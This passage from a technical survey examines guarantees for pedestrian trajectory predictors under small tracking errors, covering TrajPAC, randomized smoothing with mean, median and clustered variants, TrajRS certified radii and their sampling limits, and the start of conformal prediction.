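The dependence on the noise distribution is the most serious of these. Suppose real tracking errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Nearly two-thirds of real tracks would then have all 16 errors within 2.2 cm, a region that fills only 0.8 per cent of the box. A predictor could therefore, in principle, fail on most real tracks and still have a failure rate below 1 per cent under uniform sampling. The theorem works for any sampling distribution, so a developer who knew the real one could sample from that instead, but the guarantee would still not cover an attacker, who does not choose errors at random.

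The number of samples matters less for a test before release than for use on the road. The complaint about certainty is correct, but it also partly applies to the alternative from Bahari and colleagues, who estimate their bounds from 100 random samples.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TrajPAC's guarantee is only probabilistic but call the tool "empirically sound", because PGD broke none of its YES verdicts. They ran PGD on Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, which together had 23 YES verdicts on ETH/UCY. The same attack succeeded in only six of the 21 cases where TrajPAC had found a real counterexample. If six of the 23 YES verdicts were wrong and PGD had the same six-in-21 chance of exposing each one, it would still miss all six about 13 per cent of the time. Counterexamples that thousands of random samples missed may also be harder to find than the known ones. The check makes it unlikely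 that most of the YES verdicts are wrong, but several could be. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, PGD succeeded in all six NO cases for Trajectron++, but that predictor had no YES verdicts to test.

A stronger check would run an exact verifier on a small pedestrian predictor and compare its results with TrajPAC's. This would directly measure how often TrajPAC returns YES when a counterexample exists.

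### Later methods

More recent work addresses some of these weaknesses, although nobody seems to have applied it to pedestrian predictors. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) combines sampling with linear bound propagation. The method estimates each unit's range from random samples instead of deriving a cautious range, which tightens the final bound considerably. Sampling guarantees usually limit how often a bound fails but not by how much, so the paper also uses extreme value statistics to limit the size of the error. On image classifiers, the method certified perturbations up to 3.6 times as large as worst-case analysis could, with at least 99 per cent confidence. Unlike TrajPAC, it needs access to the network's internal values.

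Two other methods calculate the probability of failure itself. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into safe and unsafe regions and computes a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. *BaB-prob* uses branch-and-bound to decide whether a classifier keeps the right label with at least a chosen probability under normally distributed noise. Its answers matched the known results on two toy networks. A developer would need a realistic distribution of tracking errors to use either method for a pedestrian predictor.

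Several of TrajPAC's developers have since moved to randomized smoothing. In TrajRS, Zhang and colleagues say TrajPAC's drawback is that it relies on a fitted surrogate function, which can give at best a lower bound on the predictor's true robust radius. However, TrajPAC analyses the unmodified predictor, while a smoothing guarantee applies to a new predictor that combines the original's outputs on many noisy copies of the track.

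## Guaranteed boxes around a prediction by adding noise

*Randomized smoothing* adds random errors, for example of about 20 cm, to every coordinate of a pedestrian's track, runs the original or *base* predictor on the result, and repeats this many times with fresh errors. The mean or median of these predictions is the output of the *smoothed* predictor. If the tracker had placed one position 3 cm further to the left, the collection of noisy tracks would have been nearly the same, and so would the predictions. A theorem limits how far the smoothed output can move when the track changes by up to a chosen L2 radius R.

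### Why noise limits the effect of a shift

Let X be the recorded track and ε the noise, with every coordinate drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Take any yes-or-no statement about the base predictor's output, such as "the final position is past the kerb", and let p be the probability that it holds for X + ε. If an error of size at most R changes the track, the new probability stays between two limits:

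Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) ≤ new probability ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.2 m and R = 0.1 m, R/σ is 0.5. Suppose 10 per cent of the noisy tracks lead to a prediction past the kerb. Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and adding 0.5 gives −0.78, so the error can raise that share to at most Φ(−0.78), or 22 per cent.

This follows from the worst case, in which an opponent chooses which noisy tracks make up the 10 per cent so that their share grows as much as possible after the shift. Shifting the whole cloud of noisy tracks makes some of them more likely and others less likely, by a factor that depends only on how far a track lies in the direction of the shift. The opponent therefore does best by choosing the tracks furthest out in that direction, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to it. Along this direction the noise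 follows a bell curve, and the boundary lies 1.28σ from its centre. After a shift of 0.5σ the boundary is only 0.78σ from the centre, and 22 per cent of the curve lies beyond it.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this for classifiers, using an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing. They also proved that nobody can improve the limit without knowing more about the base model, because a model with a flat boundary reaches it.

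The argument doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it works equally well for attention, MemoNet's stored tracks and the repeated steps of a diffusion model, all of which are hard for exact verifiers to handle. The number of coordinates doesn't appear in the limits.

The base predictor itself gets no guarantee. The noisy runs almost never include the exact recorded track, so the base predictor could give an absurd output on that track without changing p. A car benefits from the guarantee only if it runs the smoothed predictor while driving.

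### From probabilities to positions

A predicted position is a number, not a yes-or-no statement, so the theorem needs adapting. Bahari and colleagues tried two ways to adapt it.

*Mean smoothing* outputs the average of the noisy predictions. If a coordinate always lies between l and u, its average can be rescaled to a number m between 0 and 1, which obeys the same limits as a probability:

l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) ± R/σ)

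The range matters because a single very large output could otherwise shift the average by any amount. Trajectory predictors have no built-in range, so Bahari and colleagues run the predictor on all training tracks, record the smallest and largest value of each output coordinate, and set any later value outside these limits to the nearest one. They call this *adaptive clamping*. The theorem then holds, but only for the clamped predictor.

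The bounds are very wide. Suppose the training predictions range from −10 to 10 m along an axis and the average for one pedestrian is 0. With σ = 0.2 m and R = 0.1 m, the limits are −3.8 and 3.8 m. They would be just as wide if every noisy track had given the same prediction, because the formula uses only the average, not how much the outputs vary. The width also depends on where the average lies. At 9 m the limits would be 7.5 and 9.7 m, although the network's predictions are no more stable there.

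Two more recent papers may make the mean usable, though neither tests a pedestrian predictor. Zhang and Frank tighten the certificates of smoothed regression models by also using the variance and gradient of the smoothed output. *RS-Reg* lets the user choose a probability of valid outputs, then bounds how much the input can change while preserving that probability.

*Median smoothing* avoids the problem. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, developed it for object detectors. The smoothed predictor outputs the median of the noisy predictions, separately for each coordinate. Write q(p) for the value that a share p of the noisy outputs fall below. For every permitted change to the track,

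q(Φ(−R/σ)) ≤ smoothed output ≤ q(Φ(R/σ))

With σ = 0.2 m and R = 0.1 m, Φ(−0.5) is 0.31 and Φ(0.5) is 0.69, so the box runs from the 31st to the 69th percentile of the noisy outputs.

This follows from the limits on probabilities. If Λ is the 69th percentile of the outputs at the recorded track, then 69 per cent of the noisy copies give an output of at most Λ. An error of size R can reduce that share to Φ(0.5 − 0.5), or 50 per cent, at worst, so the median is still at most Λ. The same reasoning in the other direction gives the lower edge.

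Suppose the noisy predictions for a woman on the pavement have a median final position 1 m short of the kerb, and the 69th percentile in the direction of the road is 0.4 m short of it. Then no track error within the radius can bring the smoothed prediction closer than 0.4 m to the kerb. If the noisy outputs lie close together, the box is small, and a few outliers hardly affect it. In Bahari and colleagues' experiments, the median gave considerably smaller boxes than the mean, so they used it for all their later results.

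### What smoothing does to the straight-line rule

For the straight-line rule, the box can be worked out by hand. Its prediction 12 steps ahead is 13p₀ − 12p₋₁ along each axis. If both positions carry independent noise of standard deviation σ, the prediction is normally distributed around the original one with standard deviation

σ · √(13² + 12²) = 17.7σ

The percentile Φ(R/σ) of a normal distribution lies R/σ standard deviations above its centre. The standard deviation here is 17.7σ, so the half-width of the box is (R/σ) · 17.7σ = 17.7R, whatever the noise level. With R = 0.1 m, the half-width is 1.77 m along each axis, which is exactly the true worst case. The median is the original prediction, so smoothing does not change or improve the predictor. Cohen and colleagues found the same for linear classifiers, where the smoothed and original models are identical and the certified radius equals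 the true robustness radius.

The box is exact along each axis but too large at its corners. An error can move the prediction at most 1.77 m in any direction, so the reachable positions form a disc of that radius, but the corners of the box are 2.50 m from the centre. Bahari and colleagues measure to the corner, which overstates the largest possible movement by up to 41 per cent.

Smoothing can therefore help only where the predictor is not linear. For neural predictors, Bahari and colleagues found that more noise makes the boxes smaller and the predictions less accurate. They argue that the noise overwhelms the track and pulls the median towards the median of the noise, which is zero. The straight-line rule casts doubt on this, because noise centred on zero does not move its median, however large σ is. A more likely explanation is that with more noise, the output of the neural predictor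 and the denoiser in front of it depends less on the recorded track and more on how people usually move.

### Removing the noise again

Noise of 20 cm per coordinate gives the step between two successive positions an error of 28 cm along each axis, which is large compared with the real steps in this data, about half a metre long. Few people in the training data move so erratically, so a predictor may respond badly to the noisy tracks.

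Results for vehicles show how much smoothing can reduce accuracy. Schumann and colleagues (2026) smoothed two predictors, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, by averaging over 20 noisy copies, without computing certified boxes. On the German roundabouts, smoothing with σ = 0.25 m cut the ADE of Trajectron++ under attacks of up to 0.25 m from nearly 5 m to 1.4 m, but nearly tripled it on unaltered tracks, to 0.341 m. ADAPT's errors more than doubled, to 1.504 m without an attack and 1.582 m with one. Adding the noise to acceleration and steering instead, so that the noisy tracks remained drivable, lowered ADAPT's errors to 0.494 and 0.541 m, slightly better than without smoothing in both cases. However, a guarantee based on this kind of noise would cover changes in acceleration and steering, not errors in position.

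Bahari and colleagues still add noise to the positions, but they denoise each track before passing it to the predictor. Their *denoiser* is a small network of four convolutional and two linear layers. They train it separately as a diffusion model, adding noise to real tracks in steps so that the network learns to estimate the noise. The trained denoiser starts from the step that matches σ and removes the noise gradually. The guarantee still holds because the theorem applies to the denoiser and the predictor together as one base model.

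The denoiser reduced noise of 0.24 m to 0.14 m and noise of 0.40 m to 0.24 m. A Wiener filter, a standard statistical signal-processing method, did nearly as well, reducing them to 0.16 m and 0.26 m. Denoising had a large effect on the boxes. The table gives the distance from the centre of the final box to a corner at three levels of accuracy.

| FDE of the smoothed predictor (m) | Centre to corner without denoiser (m) | Centre to corner with denoiser (m) |
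|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

A denoiser can also be useful without a guarantee. In the simulated crowd where noise raised a robot's collision rate from 13 to 21 per cent, adding the denoiser lowered it to 15 per cent.

### How accurate the predictions are and how large the boxes

Bahari and colleagues measure the results with three new metrics. The *final bound half-diameter* (FBD), used in the table above, is half the diagonal of the box at the last time step. *Certified-FDE* is the distance from the ground truth to the farthest point of that box, so it is the largest final error any permitted change to the track can cause. *Certified-Col* is the share of scenes in which at least one neighbour is inside the boxes.

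A final box that is 0.8 m long and 0.6 m wide has an FBD of ½ · √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 0.5 m. If the woman ends up 1.2 m straight ahead of the centre, along the length of the box, the FDE is 1.2 m and the farthest corner is √(1.6² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.63 m from her. Only the FBD is available to a moving car, because Certified-FDE requires the ground truth.

All experiments use R = 0.1 m, 100 noisy copies per track and values of σ between 0.08 and 0.4 m. The next table compares four predictors before and after smoothing. Social-Force is a hand-written model of how people avoid each other, and AutoBot is a transformer. The collision columns give percentages of scenes.

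| Predictor | FDE, original (m) | FDE, smoothed (m) | Certified-FDE (m) | Collisions, smoothed | Certified-Col |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.25 | 1.26 | 2.27 | 8.0 | 46 |
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 9.0 | 49 |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 9.3 | 53 |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 10.6 | 57 |

The loss of accuracy is small, between 1 and 9 cm, but the guaranteed worst-case error is 1.6 to 1.8 times the ordinary error of the smoothed predictor. The last column shows that in about half of the scenes a neighbour stands inside the box guaranteed to contain the prediction, so a predicted collision can't be ruled out there. An attacker may not be able to cause one in all of these scenes, because much of a box may be unreachable.

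EqMotion has the lowest FDE, but D-Pool has the lowest Certified-FDE. Bahari and colleagues conclude that the most accurate predictor is not always the most robust. The evidence for this ranking is weak, because the two Certified-FDEs differ by only 7 cm and smoothing increased D-Pool's error by 9 cm, compared with 2 cm for EqMotion. Their comparison over the whole range of σ supports the ranking somewhat better, since D-Pool has the smallest boxes wherever its FDE is below 1.25 m.

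A developer chooses σ to trade accuracy against box size. For EqMotion, σ = 0.28 m gives an FBD of 0.72 m. By the triangle inequality, the guaranteed worst error is at most roughly the FDE plus the FBD. For EqMotion, this sum is 2.12 m at an FDE of 1.13 m, 1.98 m at 1.2 m, 1.95 m at 1.3 m and 1.97 m at 1.4 m. Beyond an FDE of about 1.2 m, extra noise shrinks the boxes but increases the prediction error by about as much.

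Bahari and colleagues also compared the guarantee with the PGD attack that raised the original EqMotion's FDE from 1.12 m to 1.73 m. Smoothing gave EqMotion a guaranteed upper bound of 1.87 m, only 14 cm above the error the attack caused in the original model. This comparison does not prove that smoothing made EqMotion more robust, because the original's true worst case is at least 1.73 m but could still be below 1.87 m.

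The smoothed predictor probably does better in practice than its guaranteed worst case. When Chiang and colleagues attacked their smoothed object detector within the certified radius, the share of objects it found fell by only 1.1 percentage points, far less than their guarantee allowed. They concluded that the bound was probably quite loose.

### What "guaranteed" means with 100 draws

The theorem concerns the exact percentiles of the noisy outputs, which would take infinitely many samples to determine. Every certificate computed from samples therefore holds only with high probability, as AIhub's *generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) points out. The usual remedy is to widen the bound until the chance of a sampling error is below a stated level. Cohen and colleagues use 100,000 samples per image for a 0.1 per cent chance of error,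 and use as few as 100 only when predicting without a certificate. In TrajRS, Zhang and colleagues use 10,000 samples for their main pedestrian results, with the same chance of error.

The published algorithm of Bahari and colleagues has no such step. It computes the bounds directly from the 100 draws, without a confidence level. With σ = 0.2 m, the upper edge of the box is about the 69th smallest of 100 outputs, which falls below the true 69th percentile about half the time. To cover the true percentile with 99 per cent confidence on each side, the algorithm would have to use roughly the 80th smallest output for the upper edge and roughly the 20th for the lower edge.

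Even that correction is too small for a whole path, which has 24 coordinates and so 48 edges, any of which could be wrong. The table shows which draws would make all 48 edges valid with at least 99 per cent confidence. The last two columns give the factor by which the box would be larger than the exact one if the noisy outputs are roughly normally distributed.

| σ (m) | Percentiles in the theorem | Draws to use out of 100 | Growth with 100 draws | Growth with 2,000 draws |
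|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 11th to 89th | 2nd and 99th | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 31st to 69th | 15th and 86th | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 40th to 60th | 23rd and 78th | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The correction would increase EqMotion's FBD at σ = 0.28 m from 0.72 m to about 1.7 m. The increase is largest at high noise levels, where the published boxes are smallest.

Sampling error affects the published averages less. An estimated percentile is too high about as often as it is too low, so the errors largely cancel over many tracks, and an average FBD of 0.99 m is probably close to what unlimited sampling would give. But a car needs a valid box for the particular pedestrian in front of it, and the uncorrected box only estimates the guaranteed region, with no stated probability of being large enough. As published, these boxes have a weaker statistical basis than TrajPAC's verdicts, which come with an explicit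 error rate and confidence level. The theorem behind the boxes is stronger, however, because it covers every track within the radius.

The predictor's output also varies, because the car uses the median of 100 random runs as the smoothed prediction, not the exact median that the theorem describes. If the noisy outputs are normally distributed, the sampled median is typically off by an eighth of their standard deviation. At σ = 0.2 m, this error is a quarter of the box's half-width, and for the straight-line rule it is 44 cm at the last step from the smoothing noise alone.

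Taking more draws solves most of this. Chiang and colleagues gave the necessary correction in the 2020 paper that introduced median smoothing. They use the binomial distribution to choose which of the sorted outputs to take as the edges, and apply it with 2,000 draws and 99.999 per cent confidence per edge. At that level, the probability that all 48 edges of a pedestrian's predicted path are valid would be at least 99.95 per cent.

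## Guarantees for predictors that give several possible futures

Randomized smoothing runs the predictor on many noisy copies of a pedestrian's track and combines the results. Averaging them can produce a future that no run predicted. For example, the predictor may give two futures for a woman standing at the kerb, one in which she crosses and is 6 m into the road after 4.8 seconds, and one in which she waits. If 40 per cent of the runs have her cross, the average puts her 2.4 m into the road at that time. To get there, she would have to cross at less than half her walking speed, which hardly anyone would do.

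### What averaging does to two futures

The median avoids the halfway position in this example, but it can leave out a possible future or produce a very large box. With noise of σ = 0.2 m and a perturbation radius of 0.1 m, the certified box runs from the 31st to the 69th percentile of the noisy outputs. If 40 per cent of the runs cross, the box stretches from the kerb to 6 m into the road, but if 25 per cent cross, the whole box lies at the kerb. In the second case the guarantee is valid, but the planner gets no information about the crossing that a quarter of the runs predicted.

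The median can also produce a future that no run predicted, because it is taken separately for each coordinate. Suppose a third of the runs predict that a pedestrian will walk left along the pavement, a third that she will walk right and a third that she will cross. Her median position is then her current one, both along the pavement and across it, so the smoothed predictor forecasts that she will stand still.

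*α-smoothing* sorts the noisy outputs for each coordinate, discards a share α at each end and averages the rest. It equals the mean when α = 0 and approaches the median as α nears one half. Zhang and Frank treat it as the state of the art for smoothed regression, but their own method gave tighter certificates on a task with rotated handwritten digits. Their method predicts a single number, however, so it doesn't help with several futures.

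α-smoothing can still mix two futures after discarding the extremes. Figueiredo and colleagues show that its output then jumps between a few evenly spaced values. With 30 noisy runs and α = 0.4, 12 runs are dropped at each end and six remain. If the woman waits in all six, the smoothed path ends at the kerb. If she crosses in one of them, it ends 1 m into the road, with two it ends at 2 m, and so on up to 6 m. When each run has a 40 per cent chance of crossing, the smoothed path ends at the kerb 58 per cent of the time and shows a full crossing 2 per cent of the time. In the remaining 40 per cent, it ends 1 to 5 m into the road, where none of the runs end.

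### Averaging in tests on vehicles

Schumann and colleagues at Delft University of Technology showed in their 2026 smoothing tests on vehicles that averaging can still help against attacks. When a predictor draws several paths per run, their formula averages the first path of every run, then the second, and so on, even if these paths show different behaviours. The table gives results on simulated left turns and on recordings from German roundabouts, with σ = 0.25 m and whichever kind of noise suited each predictor better overall.

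| Predictor and data | Noise added to | ADE without attack, original / smoothed (m) | ADE with attack of up to 1 m, original / smoothed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, simulator | Positions | 0.473 / 0.471 | 2.057 / 2.020 |
| ADAPT, simulator | Acceleration and steering | 1.169 / 1.164 | 2.952 / 1.428 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | Positions | 0.116 / 0.341 | 6.335 / 2.708 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | Acceleration and steering | 0.537 / 0.494 | 0.747 / 0.569 |

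Smoothing reduced the error under attack in all four rows, though only by 2 per cent in the first. According to the abstract, it does not compromise accuracy on ordinary data, but the results section lists Trajectron++ on roundabouts as an exception. Badly chosen noise can increase the error even under attack. For example, strong noise on acceleration and steering raised the roundabout error of Trajectron++ from 4.989 to 10.604 m under attacks of up to 0.25 m.

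Training on noisy tracks helped Trajectron++ a great deal. With weak noise on acceleration and steering, its roundabout error under the same attacks fell to 0.487 m, although its error without an attack was still 0.376 m. This training helped ADAPT only when the noise was on positions.

The attacks may not have been the worst possible for the smoothed predictors. With strong position noise, ADAPT's error on the simulator data fell from 6.576 m without an attack to 5.716 m under the strongest one, and an attack tuned to the smoothed predictor should not make it more accurate. Schumann and colleagues left open whether certificates would give trajectory regions small enough to be useful.

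### A box for every mode

Bahari and colleagues certify each possible future separately. They use a version of EqMotion with 20 outputs, each meant to capture a specific behaviour. For each output, they take the median over the noisy runs and compute a box around every position, as they do for a single path. They report scores for the output with the lowest Certified-FDE, which is the distance from the ground truth to the farthest point of the final box.

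| Version of smoothed EqMotion | FDE (m) | Centre of final box to corner (m) | Certified-FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path | 1.13 | 0.99 | 2.07 |
| Best of 20 modes | 0.39 | 0.64 | 1.38 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this method differently in TrajRS, but the 2025 text clearly states that all modes receive boxes before the selection.

The second row looks better than what a car would achieve, because selecting the best mode requires the ground truth. A moving car would have to consider all 20 modes. The selection also favours small boxes, because a large box has a more distant farthest point, so the boxes of the other 19 modes may be larger than 0.64 m on average. Even at the reported size, 20 square final boxes that did not overlap would cover 16 m², compared with 2 m² for the single path, so a planner that avoided them all would have much less room.

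The figure of 1.38 m means that, on average over the test tracks, at least one of the 20 predicted paths ends within 1.38 m of the true final position, no matter how the track changes within a radius of 0.1 m. This is robustness for the optimal prediction, with a threshold on the final error. The earlier reservation about boxes estimated from only 100 runs applies more strongly here, because 20 paths have 960 box edges, while a single path has 48.

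This method also depends on how the predictor numbers its futures. If output 7 means "crosses" on every noisy copy, its median is a sensible crossing path. But when a predictor draws paths at random, path 7 may cross in one run and wait in the next. Each numbered path then has the same distribution over the runs, so all 20 medians are practically the same path and the separate modes are lost. MID and Trajectron++ draw their paths at random, so using this method with them would first require matching similar paths between runs.

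### A verdict instead of a position

TrajRS avoids the matching problem by certifying a yes-or-no statement about the predictions. For each noisy run, it checks either whether the closest predicted path lies within the safety threshold s of the ground truth (robustness for the optimal prediction) or whether every predicted path does (robustness for all possible predictions).

Either event turns a run with any number of paths into a single verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". The smoothing theorem of Cohen and colleagues then applies directly, because it covers any function that sorts inputs into categories, including a random one. The procedure has four steps:

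1. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every track in the scene, n times, and run the predictor on each noisy copy.
2. Count the runs in which the event occurs.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the event's true probability. Zhang and colleagues allow a 0.1 per cent chance that p is too high.
4. If p is greater than one half, return the certified radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise return no certificate.

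The formula follows from a limit on how much shifting the track can change a probability. An error of size R can lower p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), which equals one half when R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 runs are safe and σ is 0.3 m. The lower bound on p is then about 0.89, and Φ⁻¹(0.89) is 1.23, so the certified radius is 0.37 m. "Safe" remains the majority verdict for any error up to that size.

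In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used 500 random samples from ETH/UCY and 10,000 noisy runs for each. More noise gave larger certified radii. After smoothing, Trajectron++'s ADE improved from 0.29 to 0.26 m, but MemoNet's rose from 0.21 to 0.59 m at σ = 1 m, so their conclusion that more noise causes no severe loss of accuracy does not hold for MemoNet. Part of the improvement for Trajectron++ may come from best-of-20 scoring, which can reward paths for being more spread out.

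The stricter event is harder to certify because a single stray path makes a run unsafe. Zhang and colleagues tested it on selected tracks with 1,000 noisy runs each. For MID on one track from the Stanford Drone Dataset, with σ = 3 pixels, the radius was 4.39 pixels at the lowest threshold, 40 pixels, where the lower bound on the probability of a safe run was 93 per cent. The radius rose to 6.60 pixels at the next threshold, where the bound was 98.6 per cent, and was 7.29 pixels at the two highest thresholds. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty at low thresholds to predicted paths heading in different directions and suggest that more samples may help.

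### Why the largest radii are all the same

Many of the ETH/UCY radii for this stricter event are also identical, at 0.73 m. This is the largest radius that 1,000 runs can certify when σ is 0.3 m, so it gives little information about the predictors.

Suppose every one of n runs is safe. The true probability could still be slightly below 1, and a batch without a single unsafe run would not reveal it. If the true probability were p, the chance of n safe runs in a row would be pⁿ. Setting this equal to the permitted chance of error, here called η, gives p = η^(1/n) and the largest possible radius:

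R = σ · Φ⁻¹(η^(1/n))

With n = 1,000 and η = 0.001, p is 0.9931 and the ceiling is 2.46σ, or 0.74 m. The published value of 0.73 m matches exactly if the calculation halved η, the chance of error, as a two-sided confidence interval does. Halving η also gives 7.29 pixels for σ = 3, which matches the repeated value for MID.

The ceiling rises very slowly with the number of runs:

| Noisy runs, all safe | Ceiling as a multiple of σ | Ceiling for σ = 0.3 m |
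|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.45 m |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 0.74 m |
| 5,100 | 3.00 | 0.90 m |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 0.96 m |
| 218,000 | 4.00 | 1.20 m |

Certifying a radius of 4σ takes 43 times as many runs as certifying 3σ, because the tail of a normal distribution shrinks so fast. A radius of 3σ requires evidence that at most 1 run in 740 is unsafe, and a radius of 4σ requires at most 1 in 32,000. Cohen and colleagues put the number of runs needed for 4σ at about 100,000. They also point out that, as a result, the share of certified inputs in published curves falls gradually as the radius grows and then suddenly drops to zero at the ceiling.

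Two predictors with a certified radius of 0.73 m are therefore not necessarily equally robust. One might fail at 0.8 m and the other not until 3 m, and 1,000 runs would not be enough to distinguish them. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, more runs also mainly extended the largest radius they could certify.

A developer who needs only a modest radius can use far fewer runs. To certify a radius of 0.1 m with σ = 0.3 m, p has to exceed 63 per cent, and 15 safe runs out of 15 establish that with 99.9 per cent confidence. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) develops this idea for classifiers. The usual procedure uses about 100,000 runs on every input, but Voráček's procedures check the results as they accumulate and stop as soon as they show whether the input is robust at the chosen radius. He also gives a randomised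 confidence interval that yields strictly stronger certificates from the same runs. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) instead uses a normal approximation to calculate how much the radius shrinks with fewer runs.

### What a majority verdict leaves open

A TrajRS certificate guarantees that, for any permitted track, more than half of the noisy runs would be safe. This is weaker than guaranteeing that the path the planner receives stays within s of the truth.

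Suppose the woman crosses, s is 1 m, and 60 per cent of the noisy runs predict her path exactly while the rest predict that she waits. The majority verdict is "safe", but the average of the runs has an ADE of 1.3 m, which exceeds the threshold. The median would give the right path here, but it could also fail with other predictors or more futures, so the certificate needs a separate argument about how the car turns the noisy runs into a prediction.

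The gap is wider for the optimal prediction. A run that draws 20 paths counts as safe if at least one is close to the truth. If each path independently has a 3.4 per cent chance of crossing, about half of the runs contain a crossing path. If the chance is 4.5 per cent, about 60 per cent of the runs do, and TrajRS can certify a small radius given enough runs. Yet more than 95 per cent of the paths keep the woman at the kerb, so a planner that acts on the most common prediction would not slow down.

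The theorem also allows the share of safe runs to fall from over 99 per cent to 50 per cent at the edge of the certified radius. If a developer requires at least 90 per cent to remain safe, the radius becomes σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(0.9)), and its ceiling falls from 0.73 m to 0.34 m. Cohen and colleagues mention a similar stricter version for classifiers, because an attacker can otherwise push the shares of two labels so close together that the smoothed classifier abstains.

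Both events need the ground truth, so TrajRS cannot produce a radius while the car is driving.

The radius also covers all the tracks in the scene together, so the error allowed in each track is smaller. With three neighbours and equal errors, a radius of 0.73 m allows 0.36 m per track, or 9 cm in each of a track's 16 coordinates. This is still three times the 3 cm that TrajPAC allows, but TrajRS reached it with thresholds of several metres, while TrajPAC used 1 m, so the larger radius does not show that a predictor is more robust.

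### Smoothing within clusters

Figueiredo and colleagues average only similar predictions. Their *clustered α-smoothing* first runs the predictor on noisy copies of the input and sorts the outputs into clusters, such as "crosses" and "waits". It draws a box around most of the paths in each cluster and assigns every later output to the nearest box. Within each cluster, it discards outliers and averages the rest. The smoothed predictor then returns one of these averages at random, with a probability equal to the cluster's share of the runs. If the pedestrian crosses in 40 per cent of the runs, the smoothed predictor returns a complete crossing path about 40 per cent of the time and never one that ends halfway.

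The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the smoothed prediction lies in one of the boxes, for every change to the input up to a chosen L2 radius r. The perturbation can alter both the share of each cluster and the share of runs inside each box, so the bound assumes the worst combination in which the cluster shares still add up to 1. Fresh samples provide the probabilities for the bound at a stated confidence level, so the guarantee accounts for sampling error, unlike the published boxes of Bahari and colleagues.

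A car could use such a guarantee without the ground truth, but the probabilities in it may be loosely bounded. If 40 per cent of the runs have the woman cross and r is half of σ, the theorem bounds that share only between 23 and 60 per cent on an altered track. The planner would have the locations of the two futures but much less information about which is more likely.

The bound on landing in a box also weakens quickly as r grows. With the same two clusters, boxes that hold 85 per cent of each, 30 noisy runs and α = 0.4, the guaranteed minimum probability that the smoothed path lies in one of the boxes falls from about 90 per cent at r = 0.1σ to about a quarter at r = 0.5σ. Larger boxes or more noise would raise it but make the prediction less precise. Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can become more conservative with every additional cluster, and that boxes suit some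 cluster shapes badly.

They tested the method on the simulated left turns, using a predictor called TrajFlow that outputs 2 seconds of the turning car's path. They measured how far each smoothed distribution was from the base predictor's outputs on noisy inputs, using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. On 200 inputs, the average distance was 3.80 for clustered smoothing, 4.70 for the plain mean and 5.18 for α-smoothing. Clustered smoothing's distance was thus 27 per cent lower than α-smoothing's. In the abstract, they call this a distance to the "groundtruth distribution", but they made the comparison with the noisy predictor. The result therefore shows that clustering better preserves the predictor's futures, without showing whether those futures are closer to what drivers did.

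A second test did use the drivers' real behaviour. The self-driving car went ahead whenever the smoothed predictor gave at least a 95 per cent probability that the other car would wait. Figueiredo and colleagues counted the decision as risky if the other car turned instead.

| Smoothing method | Risky decisions in 200 cases |
|---|---|
| Clustered | 5 (2.5%) |
| Plain mean | 15 (7.5%) |
| α-smoothing | 33 (16.5%) |

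Averaging made the other two methods overestimate the probability that the predicted car would wait. The clustered version kept some probability for the turn, which led to more cautious decisions. However, caution alone lowers this score, since a self-driving car that never went ahead would make no risky decisions. A fuller comparison would also count how often each method made the self-driving car wait unnecessarily, and would include the predictor without smoothing.

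A drone simulation shows the danger of averaging more directly. The drone could fly around an obstacle on either side, but the α-smoothed controller often steered between the two routes, towards the obstacle. In one set of 100 flights, it crashed 41 times, compared with 36 for the original controller and 10 for the clustered version.

These results have two limitations for pedestrian prediction. The driving test applied noise to acceleration and curvature, so a guarantee from it would not cover errors in measured positions. The theorem also requires the same clusters for every track in the permitted set, but the algorithm forms them from the particular track it receives. If a car formed new clusters for every observation, its predictor would change slightly each time, and the theorem does not cover such changes. Figueiredo and colleagues leave clusters that vary with the input to future work.

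## Guarantees about the pedestrian instead of the network

Robustness verification bounds what a predictor can output when its input is slightly wrong, but a planner needs the pedestrian's actual future position. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, uses a predictor's past errors to draw a region that contains this position with a chosen frequency.

### A circle from 99 past errors

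Suppose a developer wants a circle that contains a pedestrian's position 4.8 seconds ahead in 95 per cent of cases. The usual version, *split conformal prediction*, has four steps:

1. Train the predictor on one set of tracks and keep 99 other tracks, each from a different pedestrian, for calibration.
2. Run the predictor on each calibration track and measure the distance between the predicted and the true final position.
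3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest, say 2.1 m.
4. For every new pedestrian, draw a circle with a radius of 2.1 m around the predicted final position.

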